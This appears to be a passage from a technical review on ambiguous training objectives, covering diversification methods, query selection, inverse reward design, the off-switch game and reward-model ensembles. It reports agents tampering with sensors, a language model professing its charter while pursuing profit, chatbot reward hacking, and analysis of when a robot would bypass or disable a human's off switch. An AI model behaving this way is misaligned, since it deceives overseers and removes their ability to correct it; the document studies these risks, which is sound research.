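| E | cow | camel | camel | cow | 2 |
| F | camel | cow | cow | camel | 2 |
| G | camel | camel | cow | cow | 0 |

The seven candidates are as diverse as either method could require, because no two agree on more than two photographs. But none gets more than half of the photographs right. G is the background rule, and most of the others are patterns that nobody would want.

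The seven labellings and the correct one form a *Hadamard code*, a standard construction in which any two rows differ in at least half of their positions. Such codes exist for every length that is a power of two. They work for any intended rule, because if the correct label for one photograph changes, we can swap "cow" and "camel" in that column for every candidate without changing how many labels any two candidates share. Benoit and colleagues used this to show that, with n target examples, 2n − 1 candidates can all differ from one another on at least half of the examples and still do no better than chance.

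The result shows that such a set can exist, but not that training will find it. Networks are much more likely to learn some labellings than others. Without that bias, a developer might need an enormous number of candidates, since even 64 photographs have more than ten billion billion possible labellings. These methods therefore depend on the network being more likely to learn the intended reading than most of the alternatives.

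### What the network already prefers

To check whether the candidates follow a regular pattern, Benoit and colleagues trained two new networks on a candidate's labels and measured how often they agreed on new images. If the labels are random, the networks have no pattern to learn and agree less. The researchers tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object, and divided the ten kinds into two arbitrary groups of five.

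| Labels for the target images | Agreement between fresh networks | Accuracy of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Intended grouping | 0.83 | 100% |
| Random | 0.63 | 50% |
| D-BAT's candidate | 0.82 | 60.1% |
| DivDis's best candidate | 0.81 | 57.3% |

The candidates were as easy to learn as the intended grouping but had little to do with it. This is a hard test, because few people would look for a concept that groups cats with aeroplanes. But a similar test on Waterbirds, where the intended reading is a natural one, also showed that the methods can easily produce a regular, learnable candidate that misses the intended reading. When the network started from random weights, worst-group accuracy was 28.9% for DivDis and 25.3% for D-BAT. *Pretraining* the network, by first training it to classify ImageNet photographs, raised these figures to 81.3% and 59.1% but hardly changed the agreement between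 fresh networks. Whether the candidates were about birds therefore depended largely on pretraining.

The kind of pretraining matters too. Benoit and colleagues compared ten starting points on two tasks. On Waterbirds with complete correlation, they measured worst-group accuracy. On Office-Home, which has 65 kinds of everyday object, they trained on product pictures and clip art and measured average accuracy on ordinary photographs. A vision transformer (ViT) is a network that processes an image as a grid of patches.

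| Starting point | Waterbirds, D-BAT | Waterbirds, DivDis | Office-Home, D-BAT | Office-Home, DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet with labels | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
| ViT, ImageNet with labels | 57.2% | 22.7% | 79.2% | 70.7% |
| ViT, ImageNet without labels (MAE) | 55.5% | 38.9% | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet without labels (MoCo) | 36.1% | 49.4% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
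| ResNet-50, no pretraining | 15.0% | 25.0% | 9.5% | 7.0% |

The gap between the best and second-best starting points ranges from about 10 to 21 points, and the best one for Waterbirds is not the best for Office-Home. The MAE network had the highest score on ImageNet itself but came well short of the best result in every column, so ImageNet scores are not a reliable guide to choosing a starting point. DivDis's 70.5% is lower than the 82.4% Lee and colleagues reported, but Benoit and colleagues used a different version of Waterbirds and switched off the random alterations that DivDis normally makes to its training images.

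The search clearly helps on Waterbirds, where ordinary training with the best starting point reached only 30.1%. It adds little on Office-Home. Ordinary training of the ViT reached 75.9% there, D-BAT improved on that by three points, and DivDis did worse. Switching from the ResNet-50 to the ViT helped far more than either method.

The best network can also change when only the target data change. Benoit and colleagues showed this for D-BAT with an artificial task that used the same two groups of CIFAR-10 objects. They chose two other rules for dividing the images, one that a simple fully connected network learns most readily and one that a ResNet-18 learns most readily. The source data contained only images on which both rules agreed with the intended grouping. In one set of target data, the fully connected network's rule always gave the opposite of the intended grouping, while the ResNet-18's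 rule was unrelated to it. In the other set, the two rules switched roles.

| Rule that is always opposite to the intended one | Fully connected network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The fully connected network's favourite | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The ResNet-18's favourite | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT's first model learns whichever grouping its network is biased towards, and the second is trained to find the opposite, so the second finds the intended grouping only if that is the opposite one. A comparison of a ViT with a ResNet-18 had a similar result, although the ViT still reached 68.1% on the target data that favoured the ResNet-18. The researchers designed these datasets so that the better network would change with the target data, so the results show that this can happen but not how often. Because it can happen, a developer can't safely reuse the network that worked best on someone else's target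 data.

### Do more candidates help?

Benoit and colleagues tried to make up for a second-best starting point by raising the number of candidates from two to five. On Waterbirds, D-BAT stayed at about 57%, because the third, fourth and fifth models reached only about 45%. DivDis stayed between 48% and 52%. On Office-Home, D-BAT gained less than a point and DivDis lost almost three.

DivDis got worse on Waterbirds with up to 64 heads. Benoit and colleagues suspect this is because its loss averages mutual information over all pairs of heads. Since 64 heads form 2,016 pairs, two heads that copy each other barely raise the average. Benoit and colleagues suggest penalising the most similar pair instead, so the failure may come from the loss rather than from using many heads.

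Results on the four-part collages were more encouraging. DivDis did somewhat better on all four pictures with four heads than with two, but the collages were designed to have four equally good clues.

In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) counted how many of 100 networks followed each reading. They trained the networks on data in which several features always matched the label, and recorded which feature each network had learned best. Without a penalty, all 100 had learned the same feature best. The figures below are for a penalty adapted from DivDis, applied to real images with new combinations of features.

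| Dataset | Share of networks that followed each feature |
|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | colour 86%, size 11%, shape 2%, orientation 1% |
| Faces (UTKFace) | ethnicity 94%, gender 6%, age 0% |
| Faces (CelebA) | skin tone 100%, face shape 0% |

For the coloured shapes, the set contained every reading, though a developer who cared about orientation would have had to find the one network in a hundred that followed it. For the faces, a developer who wanted software to judge age or face shape would have had no network to choose. This count ignores any second feature that a network may have partly learned. Penalties that pushed each network away from the average prediction did better on CelebA, where 12% to 14% of the networks followed face shape.

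### Attempts at repair

Scimeca and colleagues mainly wanted to help developers who have no target images with new combinations. They trained an image generator on the source data and stopped it early. At that stage it produced combinations absent from the source data, such as shapes in new colours, whereas after longer training it mostly reproduced the familiar ones. About 3,000 generated images were enough to make the networks' predictions almost as varied as real images did. But with the penalty from DivDis, 94% of the networks still followed colour and 98% followed ethnicity, so generating the missing images did not stop most networks from relying on the easiest feature. The mix rate of the generated images also depends on when training stops. For the coloured shapes, the researchers measured the share of new combinations with a classifier trained on the full dataset, which a developer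 with only the source data could not build.

An earlier proposal, *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022), addresses meaningless differences between candidates. It builds on the method that penalises networks for having similar gradients. Two networks can avoid that penalty by responding differently to changes that never occur in real photographs, such as a change to one isolated pixel, while giving the same answer to every real photograph. The paper proposes learning from unlabelled images which changes are natural, and penalising sensitivity to any others. This should remove candidates that rely on stray pixels, but it would not remove one that relies on whether it is day or night, because natural photographs vary in that way too.

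Benoit and colleagues suggest building each candidate from a different network or with different pretraining, so that the set does not depend on a single starting point. A test by Rubinstein and colleagues gives this idea some indirect support. They trained five ImageNet classifiers with varied training settings and no penalty for agreement. The best of the five scored 38.5% on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, compared with 36.6% for the best of five trained with D-BAT's penalty and 35.8% with DivDis's. The best individual score matters to a developer who plans to choose one reading. However, the researchers varied only the settings, not the type of network, and nobody knows which readings of ImageNet were missing to begin with.

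A selector could also choose the training method automatically. *OOD-Chameleon* (Jiang and Teney, 2024) trains one on many datasets with different kinds of distribution shift. The selector ranks training algorithms for a new dataset from the dataset's characteristics, without running any of them, and it picked good ones for image and text tasks. Benoit and colleagues' results suggest that a selector for diversification methods would also have to account for the pretrained network and the mix rate, which is hard to measure before anyone knows the readings.

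Some failures may have no efficient fix. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) considers a developer who has labelled data from several environments, such as photographs from different countries, and wants the features that predict the label in all of them. If the misleading feature does not vary detectably between environments, even unlimited data may not identify the right features. In other cases the data are enough to identify them, but the best fast algorithm needs far more examples than an exhaustive search, which would take too long on a large problem. The theorems do not apply directly to DivDis, D-BAT and ACE, because these methods use unlabelled target data. A few very different environments can be more informative than many similar ones, and this practical advice probably carries over.

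## What does it take to choose among the candidates later?

Even if the candidate set contains the intended reading, a developer still has to recognise it. Every candidate fits the source labels, so the choice depends on information the search did not use. A developer can label some target examples, look at what each candidate relies on, or ask a person to compare outcomes. For instance, someone could watch two agents play a CoinRun level with the coin away from the wall and pick the one that collects it. A language model could ask its user which meaning they had in mind.

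### Labels on random examples

The simplest procedure is to label m target images at random and keep the candidate that makes the fewest mistakes on them. Lee and colleagues derive a sufficient number of labels from the number of candidates (N), the gap between the true error rates of the best and second-best candidates (Δ), and how much risk of a wrong choice the developer will accept (δ).

1. A candidate's error rate on the m labelled images will differ somewhat from its true error rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about random samples, the chance that the difference exceeds ε is at most 2 exp(−2mε²).
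2. If every measured rate is less than Δ/2 away from the true one, the best candidate must come first. Setting ε to Δ/2 gives a failure chance of at most 2 exp(−mΔ²/2) for each candidate.
3. The chance of a failure among N candidates is at most N times as large, or 2N exp(−mΔ²/2).
4. Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives

m = 2(log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

where the logarithms are natural. With δ at 0.05, the results are as follows.

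| Candidates | Gap between the best two | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 98 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 149 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 3,506 |

Adding candidates requires few extra labels, because the number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of N, the number of candidates. But halving the gap between the best candidate and the next best quadruples the number of labels. So a developer who is unsure how many readings to keep can keep more, as long as the best one clearly beats the rest.

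The formula has to cover the worst case, in which both candidates make many mistakes that obscure the difference between them. If one candidate is always right and the other is wrong on 5% of images, the gap is 0.05, but one image from that 5% is enough to identify the better candidate. A random sample of 59 images has a 95% chance of including at least one such image.

A small gap between two candidates can mean that they are almost equally good, so choosing the wrong one does little harm. It can also mean that they rarely disagree, and those few disagreements may be the cases that matter most.

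### Labels where the candidates disagree

A label doesn't help choose among the candidates if they all agree on the image. So by default, Lee and colleagues add up the differences between the heads' predictions for each target image and request labels for the images with the largest totals.

Labeling only images on which the candidates disagree can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose there are two candidates and two possible labels, the candidates disagree on 10% of the images, and their overall error rates differ by 0.05. They make the same mistakes on the other 90%, so their error rates on the contested 10% must differ by 0.05 / 0.1, or 0.5. For a gap of that size, the formula requires 36 labels on randomly chosen contested images, instead of 3,506 on images chosen at random from the full set. This guarantee doesn't strictly apply to Lee and colleagues' procedure, which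 takes the most contested images instead of a random sample of them.

The procedure still worked well in tests. On the images that pair a digit with a car or truck, it needed only one label to find the better of two heads, compared with about 32 labels for randomly chosen images. But people can label randomly chosen images before the search has finished.

Lee and colleagues also compared DivDis with adding labelled target images to a network's training set and with retraining only the network's last layer on them. On the bird and celebrity pictures with complete correlation, DivDis did better with four labels than either alternative with 128. This is plausible because the other methods have to learn a rule from the labels, while DivDis only has to choose between two rules. But DivDis had also used unlabelled target images in its search, so the comparison isn't purely about labels.

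A single label can be misleading if the intended reading is missing from the candidates. Suppose the search has found only the "both" rule, which requires a cow and grass, and the "either" rule, which accepts one or the other. The label for a cow on sand favours the "either" rule, and the label for a camel on grass favours the "both" rule. With only one of these labels, the developer would confidently choose a rule that isn't the intended one. With both labels, each rule would match one and fail the other, a sign that neither is right. Collecting a few more labels than the choice requires can therefore also test whether the candidates include the intended reading.

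Asking about the cases where candidates disagree most works less reliably when the candidates are a large, mixed collection of models. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) compared selection methods on 26 tasks with more than 3,500 models in total. It measured how far each method's current choice of model fell short of the best one, added up over the first 100 labels. Labelling the images with the most disagreement did worse than labelling random images on 14 of the 26 tasks. The images that models disagree on most may be unusually hard, and a model's score on them can be a poor guide to its accuracy on other images.

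Kay and colleagues' method, CODA, estimates how often each model confuses one category with another, then selects the example whose label should reveal most about which model is best. It found a model within one percentage point of the best with fewer than 25 labels on over half of the tasks. However, CODA's starting estimates come from the models' combined predictions, which is risky if most of the models share a misreading. When 94 out of 100 networks judge faces by ethnicity, as in one of the searches described earlier, the consensus will initially count against the few that don't. CODA also did much worse than labelling randomly chosen examples on two tasks with uneven categories, and on one of them it chose a model that gave every example the same label.

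### Inspecting what a candidate uses

A developer may be able to choose without target labels. Lee and colleagues trained two heads on the digit-and-vehicle images and applied Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's answer. Both heads gave the same label to a source image, but one relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Someone who knew that the vehicle mattered could therefore choose between the heads using an image already in the training data. If a dataset includes outlines of the objects in each image, software could compare them with the highlighted regions automatically.

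Highlighting the parts of an image that a network relies on works best when the competing features are in different places. A highlighted face would not show whether the network relied on age or ethnicity, and a highlighted block would not show whether it relied on colour or shape. In those cases, a label on an example where the readings differ is more informative.

It can also help to know how the readings can disagree. In the diamond task, knowing that the agent tampered with the sensors only when the diamond was gone was enough to identify the right head. A system's account of its goal is weaker evidence, since the charter-trained language model still endorsed the charter in conversation after it had switched to profit.

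### Which comparison should a robot ask about?

When the candidates are reward functions, a person can compare two possible outcomes instead of labelling examples. One way to choose the comparison is to pick the one that splits the remaining candidates most evenly. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, describe a robot that knows only that its user's preferred speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second. To split the range in half, it would ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, but few people could tell the difference.

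Bıyık and colleagues instead choose the question with the greatest expected *information gain*, which is

H(answer) − average of H(answer | reward)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For two possible answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, H is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is how uncertain the person would be if a given candidate were the true reward, averaged over the candidates. A good question is therefore one that the person can answer easily but whose answer the robot can't easily predict.

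Suppose a delivery robot has two equally likely candidate rewards, one for speed and one for staying off the grass. The percentages below are the chances that the person prefers the first option under the Bradley-Terry model.

| Question | If speed matters | If grass matters | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two nearly identical paths | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
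| Short paved path or long paved detour | 95% | 95% | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Slightly faster route over grass or paved path | 73% | 27% | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Much faster route over grass or paved path | 95% | 5% | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

Scoring questions by how evenly their likely answers split gives the first, third and fourth the same score, because the robot is equally unsure of all three answers. Scoring by information gain ranks the fourth highest, because one answer to it raises the robot's belief in one of the rewards from 50% to 95%. It would take three matching answers to the third question to raise it that much.

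Bıyık and colleagues also derived a rule for when to stop asking questions. The robot subtracts a penalty for asking each question from the information it would add, and stops when every question would add less than its penalty. If the penalty is 0.2 bits, the robot in the example should stop after one answer to the fourth question, because another question like it would add only 0.16 bits.

Fifteen participants used simulated robots and 12 used a real one. They found the information-gain questions easier than those from an older method that resembles an even split. They also preferred the resulting behaviour in both tasks where the researchers asked about it.

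Information gain is harder to calculate for neural networks, because it requires a varied sample of networks that fit the answers so far. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) reduces the computation needed by letting a network's weights vary in only 200 directions. Across 12 simulated control tasks with 60 questions each, this method matched or beat four alternatives overall, and was about five times as fast as training five separate networks. Most of the answers came from a computer that knew the true reward. When the answers came from crowd workers, none of the methods predicted them well, probably because the workers wanted different things.

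Zhou and Biyik also note that each comparison provides at most one bit of information. Even with ideal questions, it would therefore take at least five answers to be sure of finding one reward among 20.

### Asking about what earlier teaching missed

When a robot has already learned from demonstrations, gaps in them can suggest what to ask. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, consider someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee. The person carefully keeps the cup away from a laptop but pays little attention to its distance from people. A robot that trusted the demonstrations equally on both points would start with a misleading belief about distance from people and would have to use its first questions to correct it.

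The method sorts task features into three groups, using statistical patterns in the demonstrations and a language model's judgement of which features are relevant. The robot keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it learned about people, and treats an apple on the table as irrelevant. Information gain is then highest for pairs of movements that differ mainly in their distance from people. The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on.

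Merker and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm and a simulated teacher. The main baseline chose questions by information gain but took its starting beliefs directly from the demonstrations. Behaviour from the new method's learned reward scored 13.0% better than the baseline after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. The largest advantage was 30.8%, after four questions in one setting. The method also beat random questions and questions that targeted the poorly taught features without first discarding the misleading beliefs, so discarding those beliefs was important in addition to asking about the right features.

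In a study with 12 people, each participant answered ten questions per task, with and without the corrected beliefs and the explanations. Each significantly improved the learned reward, and they helped more together. But the researchers gave the robot the correct list of poorly taught features, so the study didn't test whether it could detect them from real people's demonstrations. In the simulations, where the robot had to detect them itself, it sometimes discarded good information and started at a disadvantage.

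The explanations made questions easier to answer, but participants did not significantly prefer to have them. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature. This is a problem because someone who thinks only about the distance from people doesn't show how much that distance matters relative to the laptop. In the simulations with one poorly taught feature, explanations helped for the first few questions, but the learned reward then got worse.

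Sometimes no outcome in the current setting would separate the candidates. If there is no grass between a robot and its destination, no choice of route can show whether the user minds crossing grass. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the robot invent settings as well as routes. The method samples several plausible rewards, works out the best route for each, and looks for the pair of routes with the greatest information gain. It repeats this with different terrain or arrangements of objects, then shows the user the most informative pair.

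Tung and colleagues asked 25 participants six questions per task, then measured the correlation between the learned reward and the reward they had told participants to favour. The figures below are medians.

| Method | Carrying a cup over a table | Choosing a delivery route |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random movements in random settings | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Variations on the current best guess | 0.51 | 0.38 |

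All of CRED's advantages were statistically significant except the one over random settings in the table task. Participants also rated its questions easier to answer. In both this study and the one by Merker and colleagues, the researchers told participants what to want. The results show that good questions can recover a goal people have clearly in mind, which may be easier than helping people who have not decided what they want.

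### Can people answer the questions?

A person's answer can select the right candidate only if the person understands the question, knows the answer and can judge the cases, and if the cases separate the candidates. Labelling a cow in a desert easily meets these conditions. An X-ray of a collapsed lung without a chest drain also separates the two readings, but someone who relies on the drain to notice the condition may label the lung healthy, which would favour the unwanted reading. For some tasks, such as checking a diamond when the sensors may be compromised, nobody may be able to judge the case.

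The model of the person also affects which questions seem easy. The Bradley-Terry model implies that a larger difference in value always makes the choice easier. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* that people also answer unreliably when two items are entirely dissimilar, and they build this into their model. Without such a correction, a robot that looks for the sharpest contrast may ask people to compare things that have little in common.

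People can also contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of ratings that the same person gave to very similar material. It counts a difference of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale as a conflict. Conflicts made up 19.9% of the pairs in PRISM, where people rate chatbot answers, and 35.7% in PluriHarms, where they rate how harmful a request is.

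The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem, because four of its seven pairs of requests differed in ways that could justify different ratings. For the three pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 29.2% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points. One person rated a request to disable a reactor's safety systems 100 for harm and a reworded version 0. In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, so they probably had no real preference about it.

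Both datasets contain ratings, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people may be more reliable when one of two answers is clearly better. A developer should therefore expect fewer errors when people label animals than when they judge harm.

Occasional errors are manageable if they are independent. Suppose one of two candidates is right on every contested example, and the person answers wrongly 20% of the time. A single answer selects the wrong candidate 20% of the time, but the majority of seven answers does so only about 3%. More answers don't help if the errors all point the same way. In PluriHarms, the less consistent raters judged requests 13 points less harmful on average, so combining more raters would not necessarily cancel their errors.

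Repeating a few questions, with and without changes in wording, can reveal unstable answers but not a consistent misunderstanding. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer meant "informative" could answer every question the same way twice and still lead the developer to the wrong candidate. The developer can detect this by asking people how they understood the question, which is practical when the choice needs only a handful of answers.

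## How should a system act before the choice is made?

Finding out which reading is intended takes time, and a system often has to act before then. If the same act is best under every reading, the system can do it. Otherwise it needs a rule for acting on several readings at once.

Suppose an agent in a CoinRun level has two equally likely readings of its objective, "reach the right wall" and "get the coin". It can go right and ignore the coin, take the coin and stop, or take the coin and then continue to the wall, which takes a little longer.

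| Act | Reward if the wall matters | Reward if the coin matters | Average | Worst | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go right | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Take the coin and stop | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Do both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The agent could maximise its average reward across the readings, maximise its reward under the worst reading, or minimise its largest regret. Regret is the agent's shortfall from the best act under the same reading, and it can also guide training. All three rules favour doing both.

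They no longer agree if someone multiplies the coin rewards by ten.

| Act | Reward if the wall matters | Reward if the coin matters | Average | Worst | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go right | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 10 |
| Take the coin and stop | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Do both | 0.9 | 9 | 4.95 | 0.9 | 1 |

Averaging now favours the coin alone, by 5 to 4.95, while the worst-case rule still favours doing both. The regret rule is tied, and would also favour the coin alone with any multiplier above ten. Yet even perfect demonstrations could not show which set of numbers is right, because they do not determine the scale of a reward.

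The worst-case rule also depends on where each candidate's zero is set. If we subtract 10 from every coin reward in the first table, the coin reading always gives the lower number, and the rule favours taking the coin and stopping. The subtraction does not change the choice under the other two rules.

A developer can remove both problems by rescaling each reading so that its best act scores 1 and its worst act scores 0. But this treats the readings as equally important. If one reading penalizes scratches on the floor and the other penalizes injuries, someone has to decide how much more an injury matters.

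### When no act suits both readings

Suppose one act scores 1 under the first reading and −1 under the second, and another act does the reverse. Waiting scores 0. Asking a person reveals the right reading but subtracts c from the score, so asking and then acting on the answer scores 1 − c.

At even odds, both acts average 0, so asking beats acting and waiting whenever c is below 1. If the system is 90% sure of one reading, acting on it averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and asking is better only if c is below 0.2. In general, if the likelier reading has probability p, asking beats acting when

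c < 2(1 − p)

At 99% confidence the limit is 0.02.

The worst-case and regret rules do not use these probabilities. Under both, the system should ask whenever the penalty for asking is less than 1, even if it is 99% sure, because acting could still earn −1. A household robot with either rule would constantly interrupt its owner. To make either rule usable, the developer has to choose a probability below which a reading is ignored.

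Waiting can also cause harm. A car that stops in the fast lane until someone answers its question endangers its passengers.

### A written reward as evidence

Ambiguity is easy to overlook when developers write the reward function themselves, because the function looks like a complete statement of what they want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Her reward works well on the maps she has in mind, which show dirt and grass, but the robot later meets lava, which she never considered. If it takes her reward literally, it may drive into the lava.

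*Inverse reward design* assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the settings they have in mind. If Alice really wants reward R, the probability that she writes R′ is proportional to

exp(β × V)

where V is the average amount of R that a robot following R′ would earn on her training maps, and β reflects how good she is at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to work back from the reward she wrote to the probability of each reward she might have wanted. None of her maps contains lava, so a penalty for lava would not change V. Rewards that penalise lava, ignore it or favour it therefore remain as likely, relative to one another, as they were before she wrote anything.

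Suppose the robot has three equally likely readings of its objective, which value crossing the lava at −10, 0 and +10. Not counting the lava, the short route is worth 6 and a detour is worth 2.

| Route | Lava at −10 | Lava at 0 | Lava at +10 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route over lava | −4 | 6 | 16 | 6 | −4 |
| Detour | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the robot averages over the candidate objectives, it crosses the lava, just as it would if it were certain that lava made no difference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot planning for the average always acts as if it were certain of one objective, because planning with many candidates is then the same as planning with their mean. They have the robot plan for the worst case instead, so it takes the detour.

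Their robot can look for the worst candidate once for the whole route or separately at every step. The step-by-step version is more cautious and worked better in their tests. They suspect this is because the robot has only a limited sample of candidates, and a single candidate in the sample rarely gives the worst value to every kind of terrain.

Each candidate also needs a zero point. If every candidate gives the starting position a value of zero, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. Setting the zero at the average behaviour on the training maps worked best, probably because the test maps were similar. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up, describes comparing rewards with a baseline as one of several ways to avoid acts whose value varies widely between candidates.

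In simulations where 5% of the test squares were lava, the cautious robot reliably avoided it as long as each terrain had its own indicator. In another version, the robot had two sensors that agreed throughout training, but in the test lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. Because the robot could not determine which sensor Alice's reward should depend on, it went to a target that both sensors recognised.

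The robot also avoided lava when it had no lava indicator and had to work from 50 raw measurements per square. It did much worse when Alice's reward relied on a classifier that could label terrain only as dirt, grass or target. The classifier could mistake lava for the target before the robot considered any rewards.

The drawback is that the robot avoids anything unfamiliar. If the strange square contained a pot of gold instead of lava, the robot would have the same three candidates and take the same detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore expect the uncertainty to be most useful for deciding what the robot should ask its designer.

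### Why uncertainty gives a reason to defer

A system can announce what it plans to do and let a person stop it, instead of asking a question. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would have a reason to do this. The robot's objective is to maximise a person's utility, but the utility U of its possible act is uncertain. It can act at once without the person's approval, propose the act and wait, or switch itself off, which has utility 0. If it waits, the person either allows the act or switches the robot off.

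Suppose U is 10 with probability 90% and −20 with probability 10%. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20, or 7. If the robot waits and the person always decides correctly, the act goes ahead only when U is 10, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10, or 9. The robot therefore gains 2 by leaving its off switch working.

In general, the gain from waiting for a perfectly rational person is the smaller of

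E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0) and E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)

The first quantity (9 in the example) is what the robot would lose by always switching itself off, and the second (2) is what it would lose by always acting. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse than either alternative, and it is strictly better if the act could turn out either good or bad. Waiting helps for the same reason any free information does, since the robot learns from the person's decision whether U is positive or negative.

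People make mistakes, however. If the person makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, waiting is worth 7.9, which is still more than the 7 from bypassing the person. With an error rate of 20%, waiting is worth only 6.8, so the robot does better by bypassing the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not let the toddler it is taking to preschool switch it off. The break-even error rate is about 18%, but it falls to about 2% if the robot becomes 99% sure that the act is good, so the robot has less reason to defer as it becomes more certain.

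The original paper modelled the robot's uncertainty as a bell curve and assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops both assumptions and shows that the robot's choice always depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person first communicates a preference, and the robot uses it to estimate utilities. If the person is not fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty alone is not enough, since the robot in the example with a 20% error rate is uncertain and still bypasses the person.

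Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that gets a noisy signal of what a customer wants, and found that it was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty gave it a stronger reason to wait but made it worse at choosing what to propose, especially when it had more acts to choose from. The model also assumes that the robot can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision. If it could learn this in another way, it might have a reason to disable the off switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

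### Several reward models for one chatbot

Chatbot developers can train several reward models on the same human preferences and combine their scores. They do this to reduce *reward hacking*, in which a chatbot learns to produce answers that score well only because of errors in the reward model. The table shows three ways to combine the scores of five reward models for three possible answers.

| Answer | True quality | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
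|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 15 | 7 | 5 | −1 |
| C | 2 | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If only A and B are available, averaging favours B because of one faulty score, while the two cautious rules favour A. If C is also available, all three rules select it.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared these rules in a simulation that treated a large reward model's scores as the truth. They trained five much smaller reward models on its preferences, changing only the random seed. When the ensemble picked one of up to 12,500 chatbot answers, the result was about 30% better than with a single reward model, and about 75% better when a quarter of the training preferences were wrong. With those errors, averaging eventually picked worse answers as the number of candidates grew, but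 the cautious rules did not.

The cautious rules also helped when the chatbot trained on the combined scores, although they needed a small penalty for drifting from the original chatbot. Preventing reward hacking with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large, and the chatbot's answers got noticeably worse.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used real human preferences and got less encouraging results. Ensembles worked better when their reward models were built on language models pretrained with different seeds. In one summarisation test, the summary chosen by averaging five such reward models beat the original system's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five reward models built on the same pretrained model and 85.3% for a typical single reward model.

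Using the lowest score was generally worse than averaging. It also requires a correction, because comparisons between answers determine only the differences between their scores. Each reward model can therefore shift all its scores for a question by a different constant, and the model with the lowest constant could give the lowest score whatever the answer. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a training penalty that kept the scores near zero.

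No way of combining the scores fixed the errors that all the reward models shared. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in a helpful assistant's training data, but about half of the assistant's own answers after training on the ensemble's scores. Summaries doubled in length when the aim was quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes a chatbot towards answers unlike any in the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

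### How much are the extra models worth?

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for averaging reward models. If the averaged reward is close to the true reward on the original chatbot's answers, training on it should also improve the true reward. But averaging brings it closer only if the models' errors at least partly cancel out.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, measure how much cancels. If J models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging

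J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models would. With a correlation of 0.5, four models are worth 1.6 independent ones, and even a thousand are worth less than two. In a test with real reward models, four were worth about 1.5.

They also prove that the scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the models share. If every model raises an answer's score by 3 points, the answer may be better or the models may all be making the same mistake, and they disagree by the same amount in both cases. Detecting the error requires outside evidence, such as the known solution to a maths problem.

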